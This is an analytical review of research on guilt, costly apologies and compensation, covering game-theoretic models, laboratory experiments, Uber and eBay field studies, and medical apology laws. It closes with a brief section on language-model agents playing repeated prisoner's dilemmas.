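Suppose two players meet for ten rounds of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. If both have non-social guilt, they defect in the first round, lose k = 2 points each to guilt and then cooperate nine times, so each ends with 7 points. If both have social guilt, they do the same but also lose m = 0.1 points each for checking, so each ends with 6.9.

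The difference is much larger against a constant defector. A player with non-social guilt loses 2 points and then cooperates nine times without any cooperation in return, ending with −11, while the defector gets 18. A player with social guilt sees that the defector feels no guilt, so it keeps defecting too. It loses points only for checking, which it does in each of the ten rounds, and ends with −1.

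Social guilt must also do better than guilt that never changes behaviour. Some players in the model feel guilty, pay k after every defection and go on defecting. In a ten-round game, the socially guilty player has the advantage over these unreformed defectors, when the two are equally common, if

k > c + m/9.

It has the advantage over constant defectors if

k + 11m < 9(b − c).

With b = 2 and c = 1, both conditions can hold only if m is below 0.72. Guilt must hurt enough to make repeated defection unprofitable, and finding out what the partner feels must reduce a player's payoff by only a fairly small amount.

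Even then, social guilt does not last indefinitely. Once most players have it, players with non-social guilt do slightly better because they don't lose payoff by checking. As these players spread, constant defectors exploit them and take over, and social guilt can then return. Unconditional cooperators can also displace socially guilty players if k + m is greater than c, because guilt never reduces their payoff. Constant defectors can easily exploit these cooperators too.

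In a population of 100 players who could all meet each other, social guilt was most common when checking reduced a player's payoff only slightly and k was about equal to c. Non-social guilt did not evolve.

### Populations with few neighbours

People usually deal with a limited circle, so Cimpeanu and colleagues also placed players in networks where they could meet and copy only their neighbours. One was a grid of 900 players with four neighbours each. The other was a scale-free network of 1,000 players with an average of four neighbours, in which most players have few connections and a few have very many.

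On the grid, with b = 2 and a checking cost of 0 or 0.1, social guilt dominated for k from about 1 to 8, whereas it had done well only near k = 1 when any player could meet any other. Some players with non-social guilt also survived when the checking cost was higher. In the scale-free network with b = 4, non-social guilt became common across almost the full range of costs, and cooperation was higher than on the grid.

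Neighbourhoods protect players who feel guilt because successful strategies spread locally. Players who cooperate after feeling guilty form clusters and deal mostly with each other, so a constant defector can exploit only those at the edge. Players inside a cluster have little need to check whether their partners feel guilty.

Guilt does not explain all of this cooperation, however, because clusters also protect players who always cooperate and never feel guilty. On the grid with b = 4, these unconditional cooperators dominated for a wide range of costs, and players with social guilt dominated only when k was high.

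### The objection that people can act

All of these models assume some connection between feeling guilty and appearing guilty, but people can pretend. The assumption is strongest in the models of social guilt, where a player who checks its partner always learns the truth. If a constant defector could display guilt without feeling it, a socially guilty partner would cooperate from the second round on, and social guilt would offer no more protection than non-social guilt. With the values used above, the pretender would earn 18 points, compared with 6.9 for an honest player.

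There is also some evidence that guilt is hard to recognise. O'Connor cites the philosophers Michael Deem and Grant Ramsey, who point out that guilt, unlike fear and anger, has no typical facial expression or posture. She accepts that guilt therefore does not seem to have evolved only to signal good intentions. But she replies that displays of guilt can still be slightly trustworthy, and that this is enough to considerably reduce how costly an apology must be to be credible. If a display is unconvincing, the cost of the apology still helps guard against insincerity.

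The calculations above support this reply for long relationships with unforgiving partners. But the model keeps p fixed, whereas a faker who became a better actor would earn more, and others would copy them. In a 20-round relationship, a rise in p from 90% to 99% would raise the necessary cost from nothing to 0.68 points. Rosenstock and O'Connor suggest that selection might also make people better at reading emotions, but their model includes neither change, so it cannot show whether fakers or the people judging them would gain.

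Sincere people may also fail to look guilty, a possibility the model excludes. If victims rejected one sincere apology in ten, a pair of guilt-prone players who each made one mistake in a hundred moves would break up about once every 500 rounds. If each made one mistake in ten moves, they would break up about once every 50 rounds. Victims who try harder to detect fake apologies could therefore end many honest relationships when mistakes are frequent.

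## Laboratory experiments on costly apologies

The models of apology payments and guilt assume a rule for when a victim forgives. Experiments examine what people actually do, usually by having a partner harm them in a game or an imagined story and then varying the apology. A costly apology might persuade people to forgive by compensating them for part of their loss or by showing them that the offender wants to keep the relationship. A cost that never reaches the victim should therefore have an effect if this information matters, but not if only compensation does.

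### Words and penance after a broken agreement

In *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002) had 225 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner that was really a program. Each player got 3.6 points if both cooperated and 0.03 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 points and the other player got none. Points raised a student's chance of winning $10. The students first read a tutorial on the benefits of cooperation, and nearly all of them cooperated.

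After 5 or 15 rounds the program defected. It then either blamed the experimenter for taking the wrong card or admitted that it had wanted to do better for itself, and it kept defecting for several more rounds before apologising and proposing a return to cooperation. Some students received only the apology and proposal. The program also offered others one or two rounds of penance, in which it would cooperate while they defected. The experimenter later announced that five rounds remained, so students had less and less reason to cooperate for the sake of future rounds.

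| What came with the apology | Cooperative choices in the last five rounds | Cooperated in the final round | Defected in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 2.16 | 24% | 40% |
| One round of penance | 3.50 | 36% | 11% |
| Two rounds of penance | 3.32 | 47% | 15% |

One round of penance added 1.34 cooperative choices, about 0.7 standard deviations. Two rounds did no better than one.

The payoffs may explain why the size of the penance made so little difference. On average the students cooperated in four of the rounds in which the program defected, so the program gained 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 points by exploiting them. It lost 3.6 points in a single round of penance, so even the small penance exceeded the gain from defecting, as the payment models require to deter fake apologisers. But the students had lost about 21 points and received only 4 or 8 in the penance rounds, far short of full compensation.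 Bottom and colleagues conclude that penance worked mainly as a sign of commitment, but their design can't establish this, because penance also gave the victim points.

The researchers also let the victim choose the penance. When the program asked "What will it take for you to cooperate again?", 26 of 43 students requested nothing, and the whole group averaged only about 1.9 cooperative choices. Suspecting that this wording shifted responsibility to the victim, the researchers recruited 40 more students and changed the question to "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" This group averaged 3.85 cooperative choices and asked for about one and a half rounds of penance. Because these students joined later, differences between the groups could account for part of the improvement.

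The experiment is much weaker evidence about words alone, because every student received an apology. Bottom and colleagues compare the result with the game-theoretic prediction that nobody will cooperate once they know when the game will end, but people often cooperate then without any apology. *Sorries seem to have the harder words*, a study of the language of apologies, cites the experiment as showing that victims were more likely to resume cooperation if their partner apologised, but the experiment cannot show this because it had no group whose partners stayed silent.

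### Costs that bring the victim nothing

In *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009) separated the offender's cost from the victim's gain. In their model, a costly apology shows how much the offender values the relationship with the victim, which may differ from how the offender treats other people.

Japanese students took part in three experiments. In the first, they imagined that a friend had failed to return a borrowed dictionary and then apologised, with or without buying them lunch. The lunch cost the friend money but also benefited the victim. In the second, the friend made a sacrifice that did not benefit the victim, by cancelling a flight, giving up a shift at work or coming to an early class just to apologise sooner.

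The third experiment used real money. The researchers told each student that a partner, whom they had invented, had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and passed on 200. The student then received the message "I am sorry but I had no choice." Half of the students believed that the partner had paid the experimenter 500 yen to send it, and half believed that sending it had been free.

Students rated the apology's sincerity from 1 to 5. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

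| Cost of the apology | Students | Free apology | Costly apology | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch for the victim | 60 | 2.27 | 3.23 | 0.88 |
| Inconvenience to the offender | 77 | 3.17 | 4.00 | 1.04 |
| 500-yen fee | 42 | 2.81 | 4.05 | 1.11 |

The effects were large even when the victim gained nothing, so compensation cannot be the whole explanation. In the third experiment, students could also send the partner a complaint. Seven of the 21 who received a free apology complained, compared with one of the 21 who received a costly one. Complaints were the only behaviour measured in the three experiments, and the difference is barely statistically significant.

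Paying the fee allowed a partner to write a personal message as well as to apologise, while a partner who did not pay had to copy out a stock message. The students may therefore have responded partly to the belief that the partner had chosen the words. The second experiment doesn't have this problem, but its offences were imaginary.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested two other explanations. One was that victims might think people who make costly apologies are nicer in general. In a follow-up with 20 students, the partner had treated two people unfairly, then paid to apologise to one and apologised to the other for free. Students who received the paid apology rated it as more sincere than those who received the free one (4.56 against 3.45), even though the partner's overall conduct was the same.

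Victims might also feel better because the offender's loss or their own gain makes the two of them even. To test this, the researchers gave 93 people different endings to a story about a friend who took their textbook without asking.

| What happened | Cost to the offender | Benefit to the victim | Sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend apologised | none | none | 3.83 |
| The friend apologised, and by luck a professor praised the victim for having the book | none | yes | 4.00 |
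| The friend apologised, but a train accident stranded the friend for an hour | one hour, by accident | none | 3.41 |
| The friend waited an hour to apologise | one hour, by choice | none | 4.67 |

The apology seemed more sincere when the friend chose to spend the hour, but not when the victim had good luck or the offender had bad luck. Of these results, this one most clearly favours information over compensation, although it concerns how sincere an apology seems and not whether the victim cooperates afterwards.

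### From sincerity to forgiveness

A victim may believe an apology and still refuse to forgive, or forgive because the relationship is too useful to lose. In another follow-up, Ohtsubo and Watanabe made it clear that the offender could not have foreseen the harm. The costly apology still seemed more sincere (d = 0.69), but it did not significantly increase willingness to forgive. The difference in forgiveness was about 0.3 standard deviations, too small for a study of 70 people to detect reliably.

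In *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, Ohtsubo and Higuchi later used a larger design with unintentional, ambiguous and malicious offences. Costly apologies increased both perceived sincerity and forgiveness, though the effect on sincerity was stronger. The earlier null result on forgiveness was therefore probably due to a small sample.

The effect on sincerity does not seem to be limited to Japan. Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues (2012), in *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?*, again asked people to imagine an offence by a friend, this time in Chile, China, Indonesia, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. In every country, participants said they would find an apology more sincere if the friend had gone to some trouble to make it.

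Ohtsubo and other colleagues also scanned participants' brains as they considered apologies. Costly apologies produced more activity than free ones in areas associated with working out other people's intentions. In 2019, Kobe University reported an experiment that extended this work to apologies by groups such as companies and governments. The scans fit the idea that victims learn something from the cost, but they are weaker evidence for it than the behavioural comparisons because the same areas are active in many kinds of social thinking.

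A costly apology is informative only if offenders go to more trouble for relationships they want to keep. *Checking Boxes for Making an Apology* describes an experiment by Ohtsubo and Yagi in which people said they were more willing to accept inconvenience, such as cancelling an important meeting, to apologise to a valuable partner than to a less valuable one. The newer study measured actual effort by asking people to tick boxes in order to apologise, and found the same tendency.

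In *Conciliatory gestures promote forgiveness and reduce anger in humans*, McCullough, Pedersen and colleagues (2014) followed 337 people who had recently been hurt by a friend, partner or other close contact. Victims who received more apologies, offers of compensation and similar gestures came to see the offender as a more valuable partner who was less likely to exploit them again, and these changes were associated with faster forgiveness and less anger. This supports the information explanation outside the laboratory. But the researchers did not control who received an apology, and the offenders who made more effort may also have committed milder offences or behaved better afterwards.

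### What compensation adds

Victims can still care about their losses. In *Apology and Restitution*, Witvliet and colleagues asked people to imagine being burgled and then receiving an apology, restitution, both or neither from the burglar. Apology and restitution each reduced resentment and increased empathy with the burglar. According to *Understanding the Processes Associated With Forgiveness*, an editorial that summarises the study, restitution had the greater effect on resentment and anger. It also produced more gratitude.

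Restitution costs the burglar money as well as compensating the victim, so its greater effect could come from the compensation, the sacrifice or both. An experiment could separate them by comparing a burglar who repays the victim with an insurer who pays the victim the same sum, and with a burglar who gives that sum to charity. Ohtsubo and Watanabe's textbook story comes close to this, but they measured only sincerity, and the story involved praise from a professor rather than compensation for stolen property.

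The relative importance of compensation may also depend on how easily people can find new partners. In four studies reported in *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation*, Komiya and colleagues found that compensation was better at appeasing people who had moved home often, while apologies were better at appeasing people who had stayed in one place. This result fits the distinction between the two explanations, because someone who expects to leave soon has less use for information about how an offender will behave in the future.

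### When victims cannot tell an accident from an offence

In most of these experiments, the victim could not punish the offender. Fischbacher and Utikal (2010), in *On the Acceptance of Apologies*, let victims punish and let offenders write their own messages. More than 300 participants in Konstanz played ten rounds, each time with a different partner. In each round, the first player could give up 40 points so that the second received 120, and the second could then do the same for the first. To make the transfer, a player had to answer an easy quiz question correctly. A wrong answer might therefore be an honest mistake or a way of keeping the 40 points.

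The second player could then send a message, and the first could pay to deduct points from the second. In one version, a message cost 5 points. Other versions removed the messages, the punishment or the quiz. Without the quiz, players chose whether to make the transfer, so every failure to make it was deliberate.

| Version | Victims who punished after an apology | Victims who punished after silence |
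|---|---|---|
| Quiz, free messages | 48% | 65% |
| Quiz, messages cost 5 points | 58% | 79% |
| No quiz, free messages | 71% | 57% |

With the quiz, an apology lowered the chance of punishment by about 20 percentage points, but it did not reduce the size of the punishment when victims did punish. When nobody could send a message, 52% of victims punished, close to the share after a free apology. Fischbacher and Utikal therefore conclude that people expect an apology and punish an offender who could have made one but did not.

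Paying 5 points did not make an apology more credible. This seems to contradict Ohtsubo and Watanabe, but the two fees were very different in proportion to the offender's gain. A player who answered wrongly on purpose saved 40 points, so a 5-point fee left most of the gain. In the Japanese experiment, the 500-yen fee exceeded the 300 yen that the unfair partner had gained over an equal split. A victim who judges an apology by whether a fake apologiser would find it worthwhile should therefore find only the 500-yen apology more credible.

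The version without the quiz suggests that apologising for a deliberate offence leaves the offender worse off than staying silent. Apologisers lost 45 points on average, and silent offenders lost 30. *On the acceptance of apologies* (Fischbacher and Utikal, 2013), the published paper, repeats this conclusion. But the 2010 figures imply only about seven apologies among the 44 offences in the no-quiz version, so 71% means five victims out of seven.

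Other experiments support the same conclusion. Fischbacher and Utikal describe one by Skarlicki and colleagues in which people rejected an unfair division of money more often if an apology came with it. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) recounts a study by Kim and colleagues in which participants watched an interview with a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology earned more trust than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but less when it was dishonesty. Apologising means admitting the offence, which helps an offender who may have made a mistake but harms one whose motives are in question.

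### Whether offenders apologise to escape punishment

Fischbacher and Utikal conclude that offenders apologise mainly out of fear of punishment rather than remorse. Offenders apologised after 41% of wrong answers when victims could punish them, and after 9% when victims could not.

Another explanation is that the threat of punishment also changed who the offenders were. Players who tried to answer correctly succeeded about 85% of the time. If 68% of second players answered correctly, about 80% tried to. About 12% therefore made an honest mistake and 20% answered wrongly on purpose, so honest mistakes were about three-eighths of the wrong answers. The same calculation for the other versions gives the following estimates, all for cases in which the first player had answered correctly.

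| Version | Correct answers | Estimated honest mistakes, as a share of wrong answers | Wrong answers followed by an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment, free messages | 68% | 38% | 41% |
| No punishment | 42% | 13% | 9% |
| Punishment, messages cost 5 points | 71% | 43% | 30% |

The share of apologies rises and falls roughly with the share of honest mistakes. The figures for free messages are about what we would expect if nearly all honest players apologised and nearly all deliberate defectors stayed silent. They would also fit if some honest players stayed silent and some deliberate defectors apologised, since nobody can tell which individual answers were deliberate. So the drop from 41% to 9% doesn't by itself show that the apologies were insincere.

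Utikal (2013) compared honest and fake apologies. Fake apologies were rarer and used different words, and victims forgave them less often. Some people found honest apologies unpleasant to make, and fake ones more unpleasant. These results support the guilt models' assumption that people who fake an apology risk not being believed.

Free apologies could still be abused in the quiz game. Fischbacher and Utikal calculate that a second player did best by answering wrongly on purpose and then apologising. Partners never met again, so a fake apologiser had no future cooperation to lose, and the experiment cannot show how many times a victim would accept the same excuse.

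### Whether victims should ignore free apologies

People often respond to cheap talk, although in theory victims should disregard it. *Sorries seem to have the harder words* describes an experiment by Ohbuchi and colleagues in which a research assistant's errors caused participants to perform badly. Participants felt better and treated the assistant less aggressively if she apologised, even when the apology was private and left their poor evaluation in place. Unlike the experiment by Bottom and colleagues, this one included a comparison in which no apology was given. *The strength of a remorseful heart* reports that a simple note of apology also reduced vengeful behaviour in the laboratory.

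The effect is not reliable, however. According to Fischbacher and Utikal, Schweitzer and colleagues found that an apology restored trust in a repeated game only when it came with a promise of better behaviour. *When the Underdog Apologizes*, a recent experiment on relations between ethnic groups, compared people who received an apology from representatives of the Roma minority with people who did not (178 people in total). The apology had almost no effect on forgiveness (d = 0.08) and a modest one on trust (d = 0.40). An apology on behalf of a group is weak evidence of what any one member will do, so the result may not apply to two people who know each other.

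Words can help partly because offender and victim often both want to cooperate again. In the game that Bottom and colleagues used, a victim who resumed cooperation lost only 0.03 points if the offender defected again, and gained 3.57 points a round if cooperation recovered. The victim therefore needs hardly any evidence of sincerity, and the apology mainly helps the two players agree when to start again. With the payoffs used elsewhere in this account (5, 3, 1 and 0), the victim risks 1 point to gain 2 a round, so words should count for less.

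Offenders may also be reluctant to lie, which the payoffs don't reflect. Suppose that three-eighths of offences are honest mistakes, that every honest offender apologises, and that half of the deliberate offenders stay silent rather than lie. An apology then raises the chance that the offence was a mistake from 38% to 55%, while silence proves that it was deliberate. This would also explain why victims punish silence, and why they stop doing so when nobody can send a message.

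Some of the benefit of an apology may be unrelated to predicting the offender's behaviour. The participants in Ohbuchi's experiment had little to learn about future cooperation with the assistant, but by apologising she acknowledged that they were not to blame for their results. A victim can value that acknowledgement and still refuse to trust the offender again.

Refusing every free apology can leave offenders feeling wronged. In the second study of *Empathy expectations*, 296 people took the part of an offender who had apologised. Those whose victim did not forgive them felt much more strongly that the victim had broken a social norm (d = 1.29), and they were more likely to see themselves as victims (d = 0.76). In a repeated game, an offender who feels wronged might defect again and start a new round of retaliation. The study measured feelings, not later behaviour, so how often this happens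 is unknown.

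## Apologies by companies and doctors

Offenders in the laboratory could lose little more than a few points or a few hundred yen by apologising. A company that apologises may also damage its reputation for competence, and a doctor who apologises may give the patient evidence for a lawsuit.

### Ho's signalling model

In *Apologies as Signals* (2012), the economist Benjamin Ho treats an apology as information about someone who may be good in one respect and bad in another. A company that apologises may persuade a customer that it means well, but it also admits that it does the job badly, which harms its reputation even if it pays no compensation.

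*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple model with one company and one customer. The company knows whether it is reliable, but the customer has only a rough idea of how likely that is. The customer sees how good the service was but not why. For example, a car may arrive late because the company is careless or because of traffic. After a bad trip, the company decides whether to apologise at a cost of k. The customer then reconsiders how reliable the company is, learns how good the alternative would be, and stays or leaves.

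Let π be the company's profit from keeping the customer, and let s₁ and s₀ be the probabilities that the customer stays after an apology and after silence. The company apologises if

π(s₁ − s₀) > k.

If π and k are the same for both types of company, either both apologise or neither does, and the customer learns nothing. Halperin and colleagues list three differences that could make an apology informative: reliable companies may lose less by apologising, gain more from keeping the customer, or fail in different situations from unreliable ones.

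They think the second is most likely between a company and a regular customer, because the customer will eventually find out whether the company is reliable. Like the exploiter in the earlier example of a costly signal, an unreliable company therefore gains less from being forgiven than a reliable one does, so it will not pay as much to apologise.

The third difference can make an apology informative without any payment. Suppose a company means well but is bad at airport trips. If it admits this after a late one, the customer will use it for trips within the city instead. A company with bad intentions will not admit the same thing if airport trips are its most profitable business. In a column for VoxEU, Ho describes the excuse "it wasn't my fault" as perhaps the least effective apology, because it is the easiest to say. The excuse could still work if the offender has proof that would be hard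 to fake.

Ho's theory predicts more apologies in long relationships, early in relationships and between well-matched partners. A long relationship gives the offender more to lose, and early on the other party is still unsure what to think of the offender. Ho also ran a variant of the trust game, in which one player hands money to another and hopes to get some back, and found that communication had effects consistent with the theory.

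### Late trips on Uber

Halperin and colleagues tested the theory on customers of the ride-hailing company Uber, where three of the four researchers worked at the time. An analysis of past trips had shown that after a very late trip, customers spent 5–10% less than similar customers whose trips were on time.

The experiment ran for several months in 2017 in six of Uber's largest markets and included 1.5 million customers. A trip counted as late if it was among the latest 5% in its city, which usually meant arriving 10 to 15 minutes after the time the app had first shown. An hour after the trip, Uber sent the customer one of seven emails or, in the control group, nothing. One email contained only a $5 coupon for a future trip. The other six contained one of three apologies, with or without the coupon:

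- The basic apology said that the trip had taken longer than estimated and that this was "not ok".
- The status apology admitted that the poor estimate was "our fault".
- The commitment apology said that Uber was working hard to provide arrival times "that you can count on".

The researchers then followed each customer's spending for 84 days. The table shows the estimated difference in spending compared with customers who received no email, after subtracting the value of any coupons used.

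| Apology | No coupon, 7 days | No coupon, 84 days | $5 coupon, 7 days | $5 coupon, 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (control) | (control) | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic | +0.7% | −0.9% | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Status | +0.6% | −0.6% | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Commitment | −0.2% | −1.4% | +0.8% | −0.6% |

The coupon raised spending in the first week whether or not an apology came with it, but at best it recovered less than a third of the 5–10% that a very late trip seems to cost Uber. None of the apologies without a coupon had a significant effect in the first week. Across all three, customers who received only an apology were spending slightly less than the control group by day 84. Halperin and colleagues conclude in the version published in 2022 that money is more effective than words.

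However, the experiment was not a strong test of apologizing in words. Customers opened only about 30% of the emails, and neither the subject lines nor the main texts contained the word "sorry". With the margin of error, the basic apology's effect on spending in the first week was between roughly −0.5% and +1.9%. If the email affected only the people who opened it, the upper end would mean that they spent about 6% more, so a useful effect on readers is still possible.

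It is also unclear whether the coupon worked as an apology or simply as a discount. Halperin and colleagues compared it with another experiment, in which Uber sent $5 coupons at random times and those coupons reduced spending net of discounts by 8.3%. They see this as a sign that a coupon does more after a bad trip. But customers could use the random coupon several times within a week, and each use took another $5 off the measured spending, while the apology coupon worked only once. An experiment by the ride-sharing company Via supports their view better. A $5 coupon after a bad trip raised spending, while a randomly timed coupon and an apology without a coupon had no significant effect. Via's customers responded to late pickups but not to late arrivals, perhaps because they expected detours for other passengers.

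Uber may not have profited from the higher spending, since it keeps only part of each fare but pays for the whole coupon. In the unadjusted averages for the first week, the coupon alone raised spending before discounts by about 62 cents per customer and cost Uber about 30 cents. Uber would have had to keep nearly half of the additional fares to break even that week.

### How late the trip was

Halperin and colleagues also predicted that apologies would work worst after moderately late trips. They reasoned that a slight delay can happen to a good company, while an extreme delay probably has an outside cause such as the weather. A moderate delay is then the clearest sign of a bad company, so an apology can do little to change the customer's mind. The results matched this prediction.

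However, the prediction does not follow from the model as stated. In the model, delays follow a bell curve for each type of company, with the same spread but a higher average for the bad company, so a longer delay is always stronger evidence that the company is bad. For example, if the average delays were 2 and 6 minutes and the standard deviation was 5 minutes, a 4-minute delay would be equally likely from either company, but a 20-minute delay would be about 13 times as likely from the bad one. The prediction requires a further assumption, such as that extreme delays come mostly from accidents and storms that affect both companies equally. The pattern was similar for the coupon without an apology, though the evidence was weaker, so it may have little to do with apologising.

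The results gave mixed support to the theory that an apology works best on new customers, who know least about the company. The apology with a coupon seemed most effective among customers with ten or fewer past trips, but the apology alone seemed least effective among them, and the margins of error were wide.

### An online seller that offered words or money

Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2010), in *The power of apology*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about words and money. They worked with a company that made more than 10,000 sales a month on eBay's German site. At the time, a buyer and seller could agree to withdraw a rating so that it no longer affected the seller's reputation. Between November 2007 and April 2008, the company asked all 632 customers who had left a neutral or negative rating to withdraw it. It chose at random whether to apologise or to offer €2.50 or €5.

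| Company's offer | Customers who withdrew their rating |
|---|---|
| Apology | 44.8% |
| €2.50 | 19.3% |
| €5 | 22.9% |

The average purchase was €23.20, so €5 was a substantial offer, but more than three-quarters of the customers refused it. The more customers had paid for the goods, the less likely they were to accept money. The price made no significant difference among those who received an apology, though that group had only about 120 people.

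The emails differed in more than whether they offered an apology or money. In the apology email, the company said sorry twice and gave a reason for the problem, such as a manufacturer sending the wrong goods. In the emails that offered money, it gave no apology or explanation and asked for the customer's bank details. Halperin and colleagues suggest that customers may have taken the offer as a bribe. The experiment had no group that received only the request and none that received both an apology and money, so it cannot show how much the apology helped and how much the offer of money put people off.

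The two companies also wanted different things from their customers. An eBay customer could withdraw a rating without losing anything or taking a new risk, while an Uber customer who booked again spent money and might arrive late again. A few kind words may be enough to persuade someone to withdraw a rating but not to book another ride. Similarly, the students in the laboratory found costly apologies more sincere but were not always more willing to forgive.

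An unreliable seller could exploit such easy forgiveness. According to Abeler and colleagues, eBay gave "PowerSeller" status only to sellers with at least 98% positive ratings. If 3.5% of a seller's ratings were neutral or negative, and 44.8% of those customers withdrew their ratings after an apology, the positive share would rise from 96.5% to just over 98%. The seller would keep its status without improving its service, and future buyers would not see the withdrawn ratings.

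### Laws that keep a doctor's apology out of court

Many doctors would like to apologise after a treatment goes wrong but fear that the patient will use the apology against them in court. In a survey cited in *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011), 92% of hospital risk managers said they would explain a mistake, 68% said they would apologise and only 33% said they would accept responsibility. Massachusetts passed the first law to protect such apologies in 1986, and 36 states had one by January 2009. Connecticut's law covers admissions of fault as well as expressions of sympathy, while some other states protect only sympathy.

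These laws make apologising less risky, so signalling theory predicts that doctors will apologise more often but that each apology will give the patient less information. Suppose that half of the doctors whose patients suffer a bad outcome were careful. Before the law, 40% of careful doctors and 10% of careless ones apologise, so a patient who receives an apology can be 80% sure that the doctor was careful. After the law, 90% of careful doctors and 60% of careless ones apologise, so a patient who receives an apology can be only 60% sure. The chance that a doctor who stays silent was careful also falls, from 40% to 20%. Averaged over all patients, the estimate is 50% both before and after the law. Patients who interpret apologies correctly will therefore not think better of doctors as a group just because more of them apologise.

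Supporters of the laws expect instead that an apology makes a patient less angry and so less willing to sue. Ho and Liu's main model includes this effect and assumes that patients value apologies as much after the law as before. They acknowledge that the laws could make apologies less effective, or lead patients to learn of injuries they would not otherwise have blamed on the doctor.

Ho and Liu compared the change in malpractice payments in states that adopted an apology law with the change over the same period in states that did not. For the most severe injuries, cases settled 19–20% faster under the laws and payments were $58,000–73,000 lower. For less severe but still serious injuries, payments fell by $7,000–14,000. The total number of settled cases rose at first. Ho and Liu attribute this to faster settlement, because settled cases over insignificant injuries, which finish soonest,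 fell by 16–18%. Insurance premiums barely changed. In *Decomposing the Effect of Apologies on Medical Malpractice Payments*, also from 2011, Ho and Liu found the largest benefits in obstetrics, anaesthesia and cases involving infants.

*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) reached a less favourable conclusion about these laws, which 39 states and the District of Columbia had by then. It found no substantial effect on surgeons' chance of facing a claim or on the average payment. For other doctors, the laws made a lawsuit more likely and raised the average payment. Van Horn told Claims Journal (2019) that "people sue for money" and that saying sorry is not enough. In a separate article, McMichael (2019) advises states that want to reduce malpractice costs to try other policies.

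Part of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Ho and Liu used a national database of claims that ended in a payment, which leaves out claims that patients dropped or lost and cases still in progress. This can make a law look better than it is. Suppose ten patients receive $200,000 each, and a new law leads five more patients to claim $80,000 each. The average payment falls from $200,000 to $160,000, even though the total rises from $2 million to $2.4 million.

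McMichael and colleagues obtained records from an insurance company, which let them estimate how likely each doctor was to face a claim. But the records covered a narrower group of doctors. According to JD Supra's *Doctors, Don’t Expect a Partial ‘Sorry’ to Reduce Liability*, the insurer covered more than 90% of the doctors in a single specialty. The effects in that specialty may differ from those in obstetrics or anaesthesia.

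Both results could also be correct for different kinds of injury. After a serious injury at birth or under anaesthetic, the family already knows that something has gone wrong, and an apology may mainly make them less angry. After a missed diagnosis, the patient may blame the illness until the doctor apologises. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient can then look for other evidence. McMichael and colleagues similarly interpret their result for non-surgeons as a sign that patients had known less than their doctors. However, neither team observed the apologies, so they cannot show how many more doctors apologised or what they said.

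Some hospitals have reported much larger benefits from their own programmes. The University of Michigan's health service started a programme of disclosing mistakes and apologising for them in 2001. According to a study that Ho and Liu cite, payments per case fell by 47% and settlement time fell from 20 months to 6. Such a programme requires more of a hospital than the laws require of a doctor, since the hospital must also tell patients about its mistakes. But Ho and Liu warn that the hospitals chose to take part and may have made other changes at the same time, so the programmes may not work as well elsewhere.

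### Repeated apologies

An apology usually implies that the offender will try not to repeat the offence. Halperin and colleagues model this promise as an agreement in which the customer stays after an apology but leaves if the company fails again. Suppose a reliable company is late on one trip in 20 and an unreliable one on one trip in four. After apologising, the reliable company can expect to keep the customer for about 20 trips and the unreliable one for about four. If the customer would take about ten more trips without an apology, only the reliable company gains by apologising.

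This agreement has the same weakness as many threats in repeated games. Once customers believe that the company is reliable, they have little reason to leave after one more late trip, because even a reliable company is sometimes late. But if they forgive again, an unreliable company can also apologise without losing them. Halperin and colleagues suggest that emotions may lead customers to leave anyway.

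To test repeated apologies, they divided the customers in the commitment groups further. Uber sent another apology to half of those who had a second late trip and nothing to the other half. It did the same after a third late trip. The first apology with a coupon had raised spending in the following week by about 2%. The second made no significant difference. Customers who received a third apology with a coupon spent significantly less, and took fewer trips, than customers who had three late trips but received only two apologies. Apologies without a coupon had no significant effect at any stage.

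Even without a promise, each apology should achieve less than the last. Suppose a customer starts out thinking that the company is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, with the rates of lateness above, and that reliable companies are twice as likely to apologise. After one late trip, an apology raises the estimated chance that the company is reliable from 17% to 29%. After two late trips, the latest apology raises it only from 4% to 7%, and after three from 0.8% to 1.6%. (The calculation ignores punctual trips in between and earlier apologies.)

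This explains why a third apology might not help, but not why it would do harm. Halperin and colleagues believe that customers held Uber to its promise and punished it for breaking it. That would fit the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues in which an apology restored trust only when it came with a promise. But all the customers who received repeated apologies had been in the commitment groups, so the study didn't test repeated apologies without a promise. A third email may also have reduced spending by reminding customers how often their trips had been late.

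If repeated apologies do backfire, a fake apologiser cannot keep using them on the same person. This gives victims some protection that they lack in models where they have no memory. A company or doctor who harms a different person each time avoids this limit, because each victim hears the apology for the first time. eBay's public ratings let buyers learn about a seller's earlier offences, unless an apology had persuaded the previous customer to withdraw the rating. eBay later stopped allowing buyers and sellers to withdraw ratings by agreement.

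## Apologies and compensation between language-model agents

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written prompt, and it can write an apology as easily as any other sentence. Agents built on these models can also negotiate, make decisions and play repeated games with each other, so researchers can compare an agent's apology with what it does next.

### Forgiveness without apologies

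The first experiments used games without messages. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that the early models Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But a model that cooperates readily does not always forgive a defection. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired OpenAI's GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. Each player scored 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 10 and its partner scored nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the others, finishing with 90 points to the program's 10.

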